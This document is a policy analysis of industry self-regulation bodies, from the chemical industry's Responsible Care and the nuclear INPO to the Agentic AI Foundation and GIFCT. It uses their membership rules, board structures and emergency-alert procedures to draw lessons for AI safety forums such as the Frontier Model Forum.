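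Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and adjusted for the fact that companies choose whether to take part. On average, taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of that decline.

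By contrast, their companion study of accidents found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69 per cent. Both results can be true because neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions, while an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers. Managers therefore want to learn how other companies prevent explosions. King and Lenox also expected shared advice to spread most easily when following it is profitable for the company. An AI forum should therefore find it easy to get members to act on a warning about stolen models or broken safeguards that embarrass them, and much harder to get them to pay for precautions that mainly protect the public.

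Expulsion is another remedy besides outside checks. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the programmes of four trade associations, which represented chemical makers, chemical distributors, textile mills and forest products companies. They found that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep a programme from filling up with the worst polluters. Four programmes are too few to establish this firmly, because the industries differ in many other ways.

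The chemical association eventually tightened its rules. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. The association later required independent auditors to certify each member's management system. Andrew King, one of the programme's best-known critics, thought the reforms had helped. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he reports that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. Companies that must certify a management system are more likely to have one, so the reduction in waste is better evidence that the reforms helped. Even so, the association took about 13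 years to make any outside check compulsory, which would be too slow to be useful in AI.

The programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company hurt its competitors' share prices less after the programme began. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Careless members also benefit from the better reputation that careful members earn. A safety club can therefore be worth joining, and even raise its members' market value, while doing little for safety.

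Outsiders could discover this because the US government made companies report each plant's emissions. AI has no comparable register. If the Frontier Model Forum's members were improving more slowly than xAI or Mistral, nobody could currently show it with data of this quality.

### A nuclear club with everyone in it

American nuclear operators took the opposite approach after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every US company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. Excluding an operator would gain the others nothing, because an accident at its plant could still close everyone's. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard account, takes its title from this shared risk.

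The Institute sends teams to inspect each plant and grades it from one, the best, to five. The teams usually include staff from other companies' plants. At a private annual meeting, the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and most find it embarrassing to rank at the bottom in front of their peers. The grades also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer, which requires membership in the Institute. The Institute's influence rests in part on the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, to shut a plant. King and Lenox report that the Institute has twice shown the agency its assessment of a plant, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

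Peer pressure was not always enough. For years the Institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's leadership changed.

Rees judged the Institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and plants did become much safer. But federal rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and there is no unregulated group of American plants for comparison. The Institute was also helped by having fewer members than the chemical association. Most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a utility lost nothing by telling another how to run a reactor more safely. AI developers are also few in number, but they compete with each other.

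### Why expulsion alone may not be enough

Invented figures help explain why the two industries had such different results. Suppose a careless developer gains and loses nothing by staying out of a forum. If it joins, it would have to spend $8 million a year to do the forum's safety work properly, but could produce convincing paperwork for $1 million. The expected penalty for doing only the paperwork is the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost of being expelled. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing $50 million gives an expected penalty of $5 million.

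| Value of membership | Expected penalty | Gain from joining and doing the work | Gain from joining on paper only | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | −$3 million | $4 million | Join on paper only |
| $5 million | $5 million | −$3 million | −$1 million | Stay out |
| $12 million | None | $4 million | $11 million | Join on paper only |
| $12 million | $8 million | $4 million | $3 million | Join and do the work |

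The top row resembles Responsible Care in its early years. Adding a penalty, as in the second row, improves the membership only because the careless developer stays out and carries on as before, which may be no better for the public. The developer does the work only in the last row, where the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of the work and cheating is likely to leave it worse off. The nuclear industry reached that position because insurers and a regulator made it practically impossible to operate outside the Institute.

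Better detection can replace a harsher penalty. If the chance of discovery rises from 10 to 50 per cent, a loss of $16 million deters as much as a loss of $80 million did at 10 per cent. King and Lenox suggest leaving detection and punishment to "informed outsiders", who have no commercial interest in the outcome and know enough to judge. They mention regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups as candidates. An AI forum could start by letting an outside laboratory test applicants' models, because its present criteria depend on evidence the applicants supply.

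### When a club may refuse a rival

Making membership more valuable creates a legal difficulty, because exclusion then harms a company more. In the leading US case, about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest owned a cooperative that bought stock in bulk. In 1978 it expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific called the expulsion an illegal boycott by its competitors.

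In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a cooperative's expulsion of Pacific as automatically illegal. An expulsion is automatically illegal if the group has market power or exclusive access to something a company needs to compete effectively. Otherwise a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits of the arrangement. The lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was legal. A cooperative needs rules to work well, and Pacific could buy its paper elsewhere.

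The Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, once had bylaws that made it much harder for a paper to join if it competed with an existing member. In 1945 the Supreme Court upheld an order against those bylaws. The agency could still choose its members, but it could not consider whether an applicant competed with an existing member.

By these standards, the Frontier Model Forum faces little risk at present. Anyone can read its briefs, and a developer can sell a model without receiving its confidential warnings. The risk would increase if customers, insurers or governments began to require membership. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could face the problem sooner, because a developer might struggle to sell to banks or hospitals without a certificate that its three largest rivals control.

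Published, neutral criteria are the simplest protection. With them, a forum can show that it refused a company for a reason connected with safety, and the company can see what to change before it applies again. The Forum's criteria are fairly good by this standard, since none mentions an applicant's products, prices or country. But the Forum has not said who judges an application, how long that takes or whether a rejected company can appeal. If the operating board decides, six companies are judging a competitor. An independent reviewer would make a refusal easier to defend.

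US officials do not oppose industry self-regulation in principle. The FTC has described how enforcers came to appreciate its benefits, partly because they lacked the resources and expertise to fine-tune every market themselves.

### What each rule does to a forum

| Admission rule | Speed | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Fast to start, because founders choose partners they trust | Depends on the founders' judgment | Narrow, and likely to leave out rivals |
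| Published criteria | Each application takes time, but growth needs no new bargain | Good if somebody checks the evidence | Moderate |
| Universal membership | No time spent on admissions, but more interests to reconcile | Poor without inspections and penalties | Complete |
| Expulsion | Quicker decisions if members fear it, long disputes if they contest it | Better, if the threat is credible | Smaller each time the forum uses it |

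The ratings for speed rest mostly on reasoning, because none of the studies of Responsible Care measured how long the association took to make decisions. The example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations suggests that universal membership need not delay a forum's start. But its founders were acting just after a reactor meltdown, and they did not compete with one another. Without a comparable shock, an AI forum that tried to include every developer would probably take much longer to reach its first agreement, and it could not force any developer to join.

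Published membership criteria seem a sensible compromise for the Frontier Model Forum, and they have not prevented it from acting fairly quickly. Their weakness is that nothing in the public record obliges members to keep meeting them. A review every year or two, with an outside laboratory testing members' safeguards, would address this without adding voters to the board. The reviews could run separately from the Forum's other work, so they need not slow it.

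Expelling a member would be a clumsy penalty in a group of six. The other five would lose perhaps a sixth of their budget and any influence over a developer that had just shown it needed oversight. Because all six would know this, the threat of expulsion is hard to believe. Expulsion would also cut the company off from warnings about attacks on its own models, which would expose its customers to some of the risk. A forum could instead suspend the company's vote and keep sending it the warnings.

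## Do membership tiers keep a large forum quick?

A forum that suspends a company's vote but still sends it warnings is separating membership from decision-making. Many large bodies do this from the start by selling several classes of membership, with only the most expensive guaranteeing a seat on the board.

LF Edge is a typical case. It belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects shared by many companies. Under LF Edge's charter (2021), each Premier member appoints a representative to the board, while all the General members together elect one a year. A hundred new General members would add nobody to the board, but they would dilute each other's influence. A simple measure of a member's influence is the number of seats its class holds divided by the number of members in the class, so ten companies that share one seat have a tenth of a seat each.

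A cap on seats could save a lot of time. In the earlier veto example, thirty companies needed almost 24 rounds on average to agree. If six of them held permanent seats and the other 24 elected two directors, the eight directors would need only 2.3 rounds on average with the same odds. This saves time only if the 22 companies without a director accept the result.

Most tiered bodies also have a technical committee, which judges designs and projects while the board handles money and membership. Engineers can then settle technical questions without waiting for a board meeting.

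### Nine seats for 305 members

The Agentic AI Foundation has grown so fast that it is a good test of whether tiers keep decisions manageable in a large organisation. The Linux Foundation launched it on December 9, 2025, to set interoperability standards, which let one company's agents use another company's tools. It is not a frontier safety forum, and joining it does not commit a developer to test a model or delay a release. Its record therefore cannot show whether developers would obey burdensome safety rules from a board that they had little part in choosing.

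The membership page of the Agentic AI Foundation sets out four tiers.

| Tier | Dues for companies already in the Linux Foundation | Seats on the board | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight, all taken) | $350,000 | One each | May nominate people for officer posts and every standing committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat for the whole tier | May chair working groups |
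| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | None | May join working groups and nominate people to some committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None | May take part in technical work and propose working groups |

Companies outside the Linux Foundation pay between $5,000 and $20,000 more. The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* (It's FOSS). In January 2026 Zhong Wu of Shopify took the Gold seat, giving members nine representatives on the board.

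The next month the Gold tier doubled, and it has kept growing since. The table adds the newcomers from each announcement to the launch membership, assuming that no Gold member has left.

| Date | All members | Gold members | Each Gold member's share of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 49 | 18 | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | 146 | 36 | 2.8% |
| May 2026 | 190 | 40 | 2.5% |
| August 2026 | 247 | 40 or more | 2.5% or less |
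| October 2026 | 305 | 47 or more | 2.1% or less |

The February figures come from the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the May ones from the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), and the August total from EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). Membership grew more than sixfold, while the limits on seats kept the board at nine. Each Gold member's share of board representation fell by more than half. The eight Platinum members still have a whole seat each, so they hold 89% of the seats while making up under 3% of the membership.

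Money alone does not explain this distribution of seats. At the listed prices, the 47 Gold members pay a total of $9.4 million and share one seat, while the Platinum members pay $2.8 million and have eight. A seat therefore costs the Gold tier about 27 times as much. A Gold member willing to pay the extra $150,000 for its own seat cannot get one, because the Platinum tier is full. The founders bought their places in that small tier before it filled.

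The foundation's technical committee is just as small. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), by the board's chair, David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, reports that the board appointed one person from each Platinum member and that the committee meets every two weeks. The committee reviews projects that want to join the foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's instructions for applicants, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members, or five of the eight, and then final approval from the board. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. A project that fails can apply again after as little as three months if it has made progress.

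The rules of LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation body, which hosts AI software projects, suggest how such a board might vote. A simple majority is enough at a meeting with a quorum, but an e-mail vote needs a majority of all representatives. On a board of nine with a quorum of half, these rules would let five people hold a meeting and three of them decide, while a decision by e-mail would take five votes. The number of Silver members doesn't affect any of these figures.

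The foundation has also changed its rules quickly. It had copied its entry requirements from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that began in 2015 with software already in wide use. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, explains in *Catch Them Early* (2026) that new projects for agents could rarely show "wide-scale" use. By September 2026 the board and the technical committee had approved a "sandbox" for young projects. To enter, a project needs a working implementation, an active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible case that people need it. It then has twelve months to apply for the next level, which requires, among other things, that two unaffiliated organisations use it in production. If it does not apply, the committee discusses whether to archive it.

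The foundation found and replaced a bad rule within nine months of its launch, when it already had about 250 members. But the change was easy because it let more projects in and took nothing away from any member, so it did not test how the board handles a real conflict.

### The Model Context Protocol before and after the move

The foundation's best-known project, the Model Context Protocol, is older than the foundation. Anthropic launched it in November 2024 as a common way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. Anthropic gave it to the foundation a year later, two weeks after a new version came out. Comparing release dates before and after the move gives a rough test of whether joining a large organization slowed the protocol's development.

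| Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|
| November 25, 2024 (launch) | – |
| March 26, 2025 | 121 |
| June 18, 2025 | 84 |
| November 25, 2025 | 160 |
| *December 9, 2025: move to the foundation* | |
| July 28, 2026 | 245 |
| March 30, 2027 (planned) | 245 |

Before the move, a new version came out every 122 days on average. The first version after the move took twice as long, and the maintainers, the engineers who run the project, expect the next one to take exactly as long as that. They originally aimed to release the next version in December 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on November 16.

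Most of the extra time in 2026 went into testing. Before each release, the maintainers publish a candidate text for software developers to test. In Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025), they announced 14 days of testing for the November 2025 version. They later postponed the candidate by three days, which left 11. For the July 2026 version, they finalized the candidate on May 21 and allowed 68 days.

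| Stage | November 2025 version | July 2026 version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the previous release to the candidate | 149 days | 177 days | 28 days |
| Public testing | 11 days | 68 days | 57 days |
| Total | 160 days | 245 days | 85 days |

So the stage of debating and deciding on proposals took only four weeks longer. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the candidate the largest revision since the launch. Servers no longer have to remember their earlier exchanges with each user's software, because every request now carries what the server needs, and any of a company's servers can answer it. The long test was evidently meant to give developers time to rewrite software that relied on the old method.

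A mistake could also inconvenience more people than before. Monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits were 97 million at the time of the move, and Model Context Protocol (2026), the release announcement, puts them at nearly half a billion. The new version also came with a promise to keep features working for at least twelve months after the maintainers decide to retire them, which makes the protocol safer to build on but means bad features take longer to remove.

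Some of the slowdown began before the move. In July 2025 the maintainers introduced a formal procedure for proposals (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the next release took 160 days, compared with 84 for the previous one. Every proposal, whatever its subject, needed a full review by the core maintainers, the small group that votes on changes, and by March 2026 the maintainers had identified this as a bottleneck. In their roadmap for that year, they proposed letting trusted working groups accept proposals in their own fields (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In April the project added a second lead maintainer and brought an Amazon engineer into the core group.

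That bottleneck resembles the one at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where a growing number of drafts had to pass through one small steering group. In both cases, reviewers had too little time. Capping board seats doesn't solve this problem, and a small committee can make it worse if all the work has to go through it.

The foundation's new members have no vote on the protocol, so they could not have slowed it by voting. The board decides on budgets, recruitment and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when it announced the move. The same maintainers stayed in charge. The release dates are therefore weak evidence about whether a bigger board would be slower. They are better evidence that a foundation can take in more than 250 new members without giving them any say over a project's design. There are only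 three gaps between releases before the move and one completed gap after it, too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

A protocol's popularity may still make membership and release times rise together, even if neither causes the other. A protocol that more companies use attracts more members to its foundation, but it also attracts more proposals and needs more careful testing.

Counting full releases also leaves out work that the maintainers now publish separately. Extensions are optional additions with their own version numbers, so a finished one doesn't have to wait for the next release of the protocol. The first official extension, MCP Apps, lets a tool show an interactive chart or form inside a conversation. It came out on January 26, 2026, 48 days after the move. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance for their cooperation.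 Much of the work probably started before the move, since seven weeks is so short, but neutral ownership may well have made OpenAI more comfortable building on a rival's invention.

From 2027 the maintainers plan to publish a new version every six months and to close the list of changes two and a half months before each release. The list for the March version would close around the middle of January, so a proposal that is ready a week late would have to wait about eight months, until September. Software companies can plan around this schedule. A safety forum could use a similar one for its testing standards, but it would need something like the extensions for dangers discovered after the list closes.

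### Safety work in larger bodies

Two bodies more closely related to safety also separate governing from contributing. In one, the Coalition for Secure AI, representatives of its sponsor companies sit on the governing board. Anyone who signs a contributor agreement can work on the coalition's drafts, which it develops in public under the procedures of its host, the standards consortium OASIS. A researcher at a small company can therefore write part of the guidance without a say in the coalition's budget or priorities.

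MLCommons offers a better measure of speed because it numbers and dates its benchmarks. It released a trial version of its safety benchmark in April 2024 and version 1.0, called AILuminate, that December. AILuminate grades chatbots on their responses to prompts about a dozen kinds of hazard, from violent crime to suicide. MLCommons also publishes new results twice a year for the main suites of its older MLPerf benchmarks, which measure how fast computers train and run AI models.

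MLCommons took eight months to go from a trial to a full version, a respectable pace for a body with more than a hundred members and affiliates, especially for a test that ranks competitors' products. But a developer that dislikes its grade can still sell its model, so MLCommons did not need every developer to accept a limit on what it may release. Its speed is therefore better evidence of how quickly such a body can write tests than of how quickly it can agree what should happen to a model that fails them.

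### Do fees buy votes?

Critics of tiered bodies reasonably complain that the richest companies buy control, while other members get only their logo on a website. Defenders can reply that the money buys board seats, but the technical work is open to anyone who is good at it.

The Model Context Protocol supports that reply fairly well. Its maintainers serve as individuals rather than company representatives, which its governance proposal presents as a way to stop any one organisation from capturing the project. A maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. People move up by contributing good work over time, according to the project's *Contributor Ladder*. The working groups try lazy consensus first, and a member who blocks a proposal has to suggest an alternative or say what would settle the objection. Paying dues, at any level, doesn't exempt anyone from these rules.

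Openness has reduced the advantage of paying higher dues more than the advantage of being a large company. Large companies can pay engineers to spend years on a shared protocol, and a startup with twelve employees usually cannot. The core maintainers include people who work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, all Platinum members. According to Model Context Protocol, the lead maintainers appoint and remove the core maintainers, and only the leads can propose changes to the governance rules, though two thirds of the core maintainers must approve. One of the leads, David Soria Parra, co-invented the protocol and works for Anthropic.

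The reply is weaker for the foundation's technical committee, because the same eight companies that dominate the board hold every seat on it. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings or their recordings, which makes it easier to catch a decision that serves only those companies, but watching doesn't let a Silver member change the result.

Five of the eight, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The committee needs five votes to accept a project, so these companies could accept one without Block, Bloomberg or Cloudflare. There is no sign that they vote together, and as competitors they often have reasons not to. But they might share an interest in safety standards that suit large developers, and a forum with the same tiered structure could adopt such standards before anyone else could vote.

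The elected Gold seat gives some protection against this. One representative in nine cannot stop the others, but can ask awkward questions and would cast the deciding vote if the Platinum members split four to four. The representative's harder task is knowing what the seat's electorate of at least 47 companies wants, since a Canadian bank and a Chinese payments company may want different things from a standard for agents.

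Open working groups also help less if members do not know how to use them. The foundation's seven groups accept members of every tier, and Nalley reported strong attendance in their first week. Four months later, *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), published on the foundation's website, reported that many members had practical experience to offer, but that the route to contributing had "stayed foggy". If their knowledge does not reach the committee, the foundation has kept its decisions quick partly by deciding with less information.

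Other bodies limit the largest companies' influence without a much bigger board. The *TAC Charter* of the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, another Linux Foundation body, limits each company to two representatives on the technical council and lets eligible software projects have a place there. The Partnership on AI goes further, with equal numbers of non-profit and company directors. A safety forum needs such rules more than the Agentic AI Foundation does, because the public bears much of the harm if safety standards are too weak.

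A safety forum also needs its members' consent more, because a developer can ignore a burdensome safety rule without cutting its products off from everyone else's, as it would by ignoring the Model Context Protocol. Membership tiers suit tests, technical formats and advice, where a few companies can decide and the rest gain by following. They work poorly for adopting burdensome duties, unless the companies that must carry them out also get a say.

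Giving lower tiers more board seats as they grow need not slow decisions much. At its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation had one seat for 18 Gold members. If it had kept that ratio and rounded up, the tier would now have three seats on a board of eleven, and a simple majority would need six votes instead of five.

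## How fast can a forum act in an emergency?

Membership tiers can keep a board small, but even a small board may be too slow when a danger spreads within hours. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has far more publicly documented experience with such emergencies than any AI forum. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to stop terrorists from exploiting their platforms. By the end of 2025 it had 39 members, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic.

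### Who belongs and who governs

GIFCT sets six conditions for membership. A company must publicly prohibit terrorist and violent extremist activity, act on users' reports and appeals, be open to new technical tools, regularly publish figures on what it removes, commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. Like the Frontier Model Forum's criteria, these concern policies and procedures more than results. But GIFCT's staff help applicants that fall short, and three platforms working with them produced their first transparency reports in 2025.

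The board has changed much more slowly than the membership. At first only the four founders had seats. GIFCT commissioned a review from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy. The review, *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2021), concluded that the founders' board was "not a sustainable model" beyond the short term. The board changed its rules in 2024 to allow up to two elected members, and GIFCT announced the first two, Discord and Twitch, in December 2025. Voters had little choice, since GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* mentions only two candidates.

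X (formerly Twitter), one of GIFCT's founders, ended its membership in 2025. GIFCT said X left to concentrate on its own safety work. GIFCT's 2026 board consists of Meta, Microsoft, YouTube, Discord and Twitch. Google owns YouTube and Amazon owns Twitch, so four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members already help to run an emergency system together.

### What happens during an alert

GIFCT's members wrote their emergency procedure, the Content Incident Protocol, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on March 15, 2019, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook later said it had removed about 1.5 million copies of the video, 1.2 million of them as users tried to upload them, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Social networks withhold data on shooting video*. The other 300,000 or so got onto the site before Facebook removed them. The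 members rehearsed the protocol with European police that September.

Members share "hashes", strings of numbers calculated from an image or video. A platform can use a hash to recognise a copy without receiving the original, and cannot easily turn the hash back into a picture.

1. Members and staff tell each other about violent events that might have an online side. They did this for 113 incidents in 2025, of which 14 led to a formal alert.
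2. Somebody finds material that the attacker made. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* originally set four conditions: a real attack, video by the attacker or an accomplice, footage of murder or attempted murder, and distribution on members' platforms or so widely that it would inevitably reach them. The current version, the Perpetrator Content Incident, also covers other material that attackers produce.
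3. The operating board decides whether to declare an incident.
4. Staff alert every member, the government of the affected country and GIFCT's outside advisers.
5. Members add hashes to a shared database under a label for that attack. Other platforms check uploads against them, and each decides under its own rules what to remove. Adding a hash doesn't delete anything automatically.
6. GIFCT ends the alert once some time has passed since the attack and members report fewer attempts to upload new versions. Members can still add hashes afterwards, and GIFCT holds a debriefing.

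Two other kinds of alert do not open the database to new footage. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who were active online but did not record the attack, and an Incident Advisory covers events that are still unclear.

### Where the hours go

The protocol's first real use was on October 9, 2019, after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. According to GIFCT's timeline (2019), the founders first contacted each other at about 5:00 a.m. Pacific time. Witnesses had said that the attacker wore a camera, but GIFCT did not confirm that a video was circulating until about 9:15. The board declared an incident at 10:09.

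The board took 54 minutes of the five hours between first contact and alert, and finding the video took the rest. Letting staff declare the incident would have saved at most 54 minutes, while finding the video sooner could have saved up to four hours. Still, many people can see a video in 54 minutes. On the streaming service Twitch, about 2,200 people watched the recording in the half hour before the company removed it.

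The next table compares four alerts.

| Attack | Length of alert | Distinct items members shared during it |
|---|---|---|
| Halle, October 2019 | 22 hours | 36 videos |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 26 hours | About 740 images and 130 videos |
| San Diego, May 2026 | 46 hours | About 110 images and videos |
| Montreal, June 2026 | 34 hours | About 6 |

The Buffalo figures come from GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022). The last two rows come from GIFCT (2026) and GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Montreal* (2026). A distinct item is a group of copies that look the same to a person. The counts show how many versions members found, not how many people saw them.

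GIFCT rehearsed an alert with members and outside advisers four days before a gunman streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, according to GIFCT (2022). The board declared the incident at 4:52 p.m. local time. But the debriefing does not give the times when members first made contact or found the video, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rehearsal made them faster than they were in Halle.

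The response to the San Diego attack looks slower. GIFCT lists the attack under May 18 and declared an incident at 11:18 a.m. Eastern time on May 19. That is at least eight hours later, even if the attack happened just before midnight in California. The board may have acted promptly on material that surfaced late, or it may have hesitated. In 2023 a GIFCT working group proposed measuring how long it takes to activate an alert (GIFCT (2023)), but the summaries for San Diego and Montreal give only the time of activation.

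### Rules in advance, and who applies them

An emergency procedure saves time because members settle most of the arguments beforehand. At 9:15 on the morning of the Halle attack, the board only had to decide whether the facts met four conditions. Members had already agreed what companies could share, whom they should tell and what recipients should do. Most members have no vote on whether the conditions are met, so growth from four members to 39 has barely changed the number of companies that must be reached for a decision.

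GIFCT has taken much longer to change its rules than to apply them. In 2021 it announced that its database would also cover attackers' manifestos in PDF form and links to terrorist material on other sites. Neither was ready when the Buffalo gunman attacked in May 2022. Members could share images of the manifesto, but they could not use hashes to recognise links to copies of the video on outside sites. More than four years passed between BSR's criticism and the first election result for board seats. GIFCT consults governments, researchers and campaigners as well as members on such changes, which probably slows them, although technical work also delayed the database.

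GIFCT's protocol said that "no one individual or organization" could activate it, and the top alert still needs a formal board decision. The annual report says the executive director takes part "as needed" but doesn't explain whether the director can act alone. GIFCT mentions no such requirement for the two lesser kinds of alert, which made up 18 of the 28 alerts that *Incident Response Activity* lists between January and November 10, 2026. Staff can presumably start the lesser alerts themselves, and so share information while the board is still deciding whether to open the database.

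The board's role is becoming more demanding. The same list shows ten Perpetrator Content Incidents in 2026, six of them between September 14 and October 21. In the more than six years from the Halle attack to the end of 2025, GIFCT declared only 12 incidents that let members share footage in this way.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of GIFCT's five directors has a 70 per cent chance of answering within an hour on a weekend night. A majority would answer in that time 84 per cent of the time, but all five would do so only 17 per cent of the time. If GIFCT instead let either of two on-call employees declare an incident, and each had the same chance of answering, it would have a decision within the hour 91 per cent of the time. Delegation would therefore help a little if the board decides by majority and a great deal if it must be unanimous. GIFCT has not published which rule it uses.

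Delegation is also safer when an alert only gives members information. If an employee declares an incident by mistake, reviewers waste an evening and some platforms may remove content they should have left up, but no company has to act on the alert. A forum whose alerts obliged a developer to withdraw a model would have a much stronger reason to require a vote.

Running such a system need not cost much. GIFCT reports spending about $216,000 on incident response and the database in 2025, under 7 per cent of its $3.2 million total. The Frontier Model Forum, with an income of about $3 million, could probably afford something similar.

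### What got through anyway

A fast alert helps only at companies that receive it and act on it. After Halle, the video spread on the messaging app Telegram, which was not a member, and at least 15,600 accounts saw it there. It also stayed up on fringe sites such as 4chan and BitChute. VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response to the Halle terrorist attack?*, the source of these details, still judged that the protocol had worked, because most small platforms removed the video promptly. Members of Tech Against Terrorism, a partner of GIFCT, wrote the paper, so its judgment was not entirely independent.

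YouTube, one of the founders, also missed some of the footage. Four days after the attack, the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, found a clip from the Halle video in a neo-Nazi propaganda film on YouTube. It asked how this could happen if YouTube was checking uploads against the shared hashes. A short, edited clip may not have resembled the hashed versions closely enough. People who want to spread a video have a reason to keep altering it, which would also explain why members found so many versions after Buffalo.

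Membership figures exaggerate the reach of an alert. GIFCT's list of platforms that use the hash database, or are connecting to it, has 23 names, and several belong to the same companies. TikTok, Snap and Roblox, which joined in 2025, are not on it. X's departure matters because edited versions of the Halle video had circulated on Twitter. The forum gained seven members and lost one in 2025, but that count gives a large social network the same weight as a small start-up.

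### Secrecy and over-removal

After Halle, GIFCT and its members refused to say how many people saw the footage or how much of it their systems removed automatically. The Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, urged them to release the figures, since nobody could judge the protocol without them. GIFCT still reports mainly what members add to the database and says little about what the hashes achieved.

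GIFCT now reports on individual alerts much faster. After a shooting in Memphis in September 2022, it did not publish a summary until December, and GIFCT (2022) acknowledged the delay. In San Diego, it published a notice 33 minutes after declaring the incident and a summary within two hours of ending it. Its records still contain errors, such as two dates, nine days apart, on its pages for the 2024 alert in Eskişehir, Türkiye.

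The other common complaint is that sharing hashes may lead platforms to remove too much. A hash identifies an image but not the purpose of the person posting it. A journalist's report and a supporter's tribute may contain the same frame, and one company's mistaken label can mislead the rest. GIFCT answers that each platform reviews matches under its own rules. Rasmussen (2021) added in *HRIA Response Letter*, his reply to BSR, that governments could not put hashes into the database directly and that companies using it had to offer users an appeal.

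These are sensible protections, but members seldom check each other's work. Only about 2 per cent of the database's 2.4 million hashes had received feedback from other members by the end of 2025, though most of that feedback agreed with the label. The danger of over-removal is probably greater in the everyday database than in an emergency. Hashes from declared incidents make up about 13 per cent of the total, and most are of material that shows an identifiable attack. Three quarters of the labels for types of behaviour concern the "glorification" of terrorism, which takes more judgment to recognise than a video of a murder.

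### Labels for sensitive warnings

Hashes are fairly safe to share with dozens of companies, but a description of an unfixed security flaw is not. Banking, healthcare, electricity and other industries handle this through information sharing and analysis centres, which collect warnings about cyberattacks from their members and pass them on. The largest centres have thousands of members. Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association.

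| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual people who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same, plus clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The sender chooses a label that sets how far a warning may be shared, and a recipient who wants to share it further has to ask. A security chief can send a warning immediately, without negotiating those limits first, because everyone already knows what a label such as "amber" means.

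Labels also make the risk of a leak depend less on a forum's size. In the earlier example, with a 2 per cent risk per company, telling all thirty meant a 45 per cent chance of a leak. If only three of them have the affected software, sending a red warning to one person at each reduces that chance to about 6 per cent. The other 27 can receive a green notice that a problem exists, without the details. However, a label cannot stop a recipient from forwarding the message, so the system relies on trust and on the threat of being left out of future warnings.

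The Traffic Light Protocol controls who sees a warning but not what they do with it. Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or detecting threats, according to the Forum's May 2026 brief. This restriction matters more between AI developers than between hospitals, since a developer might otherwise use a warning about a rival's model to build a better product. The published terms do not mention graded labels, but the Forum could easily add them if it does not already use them privately.

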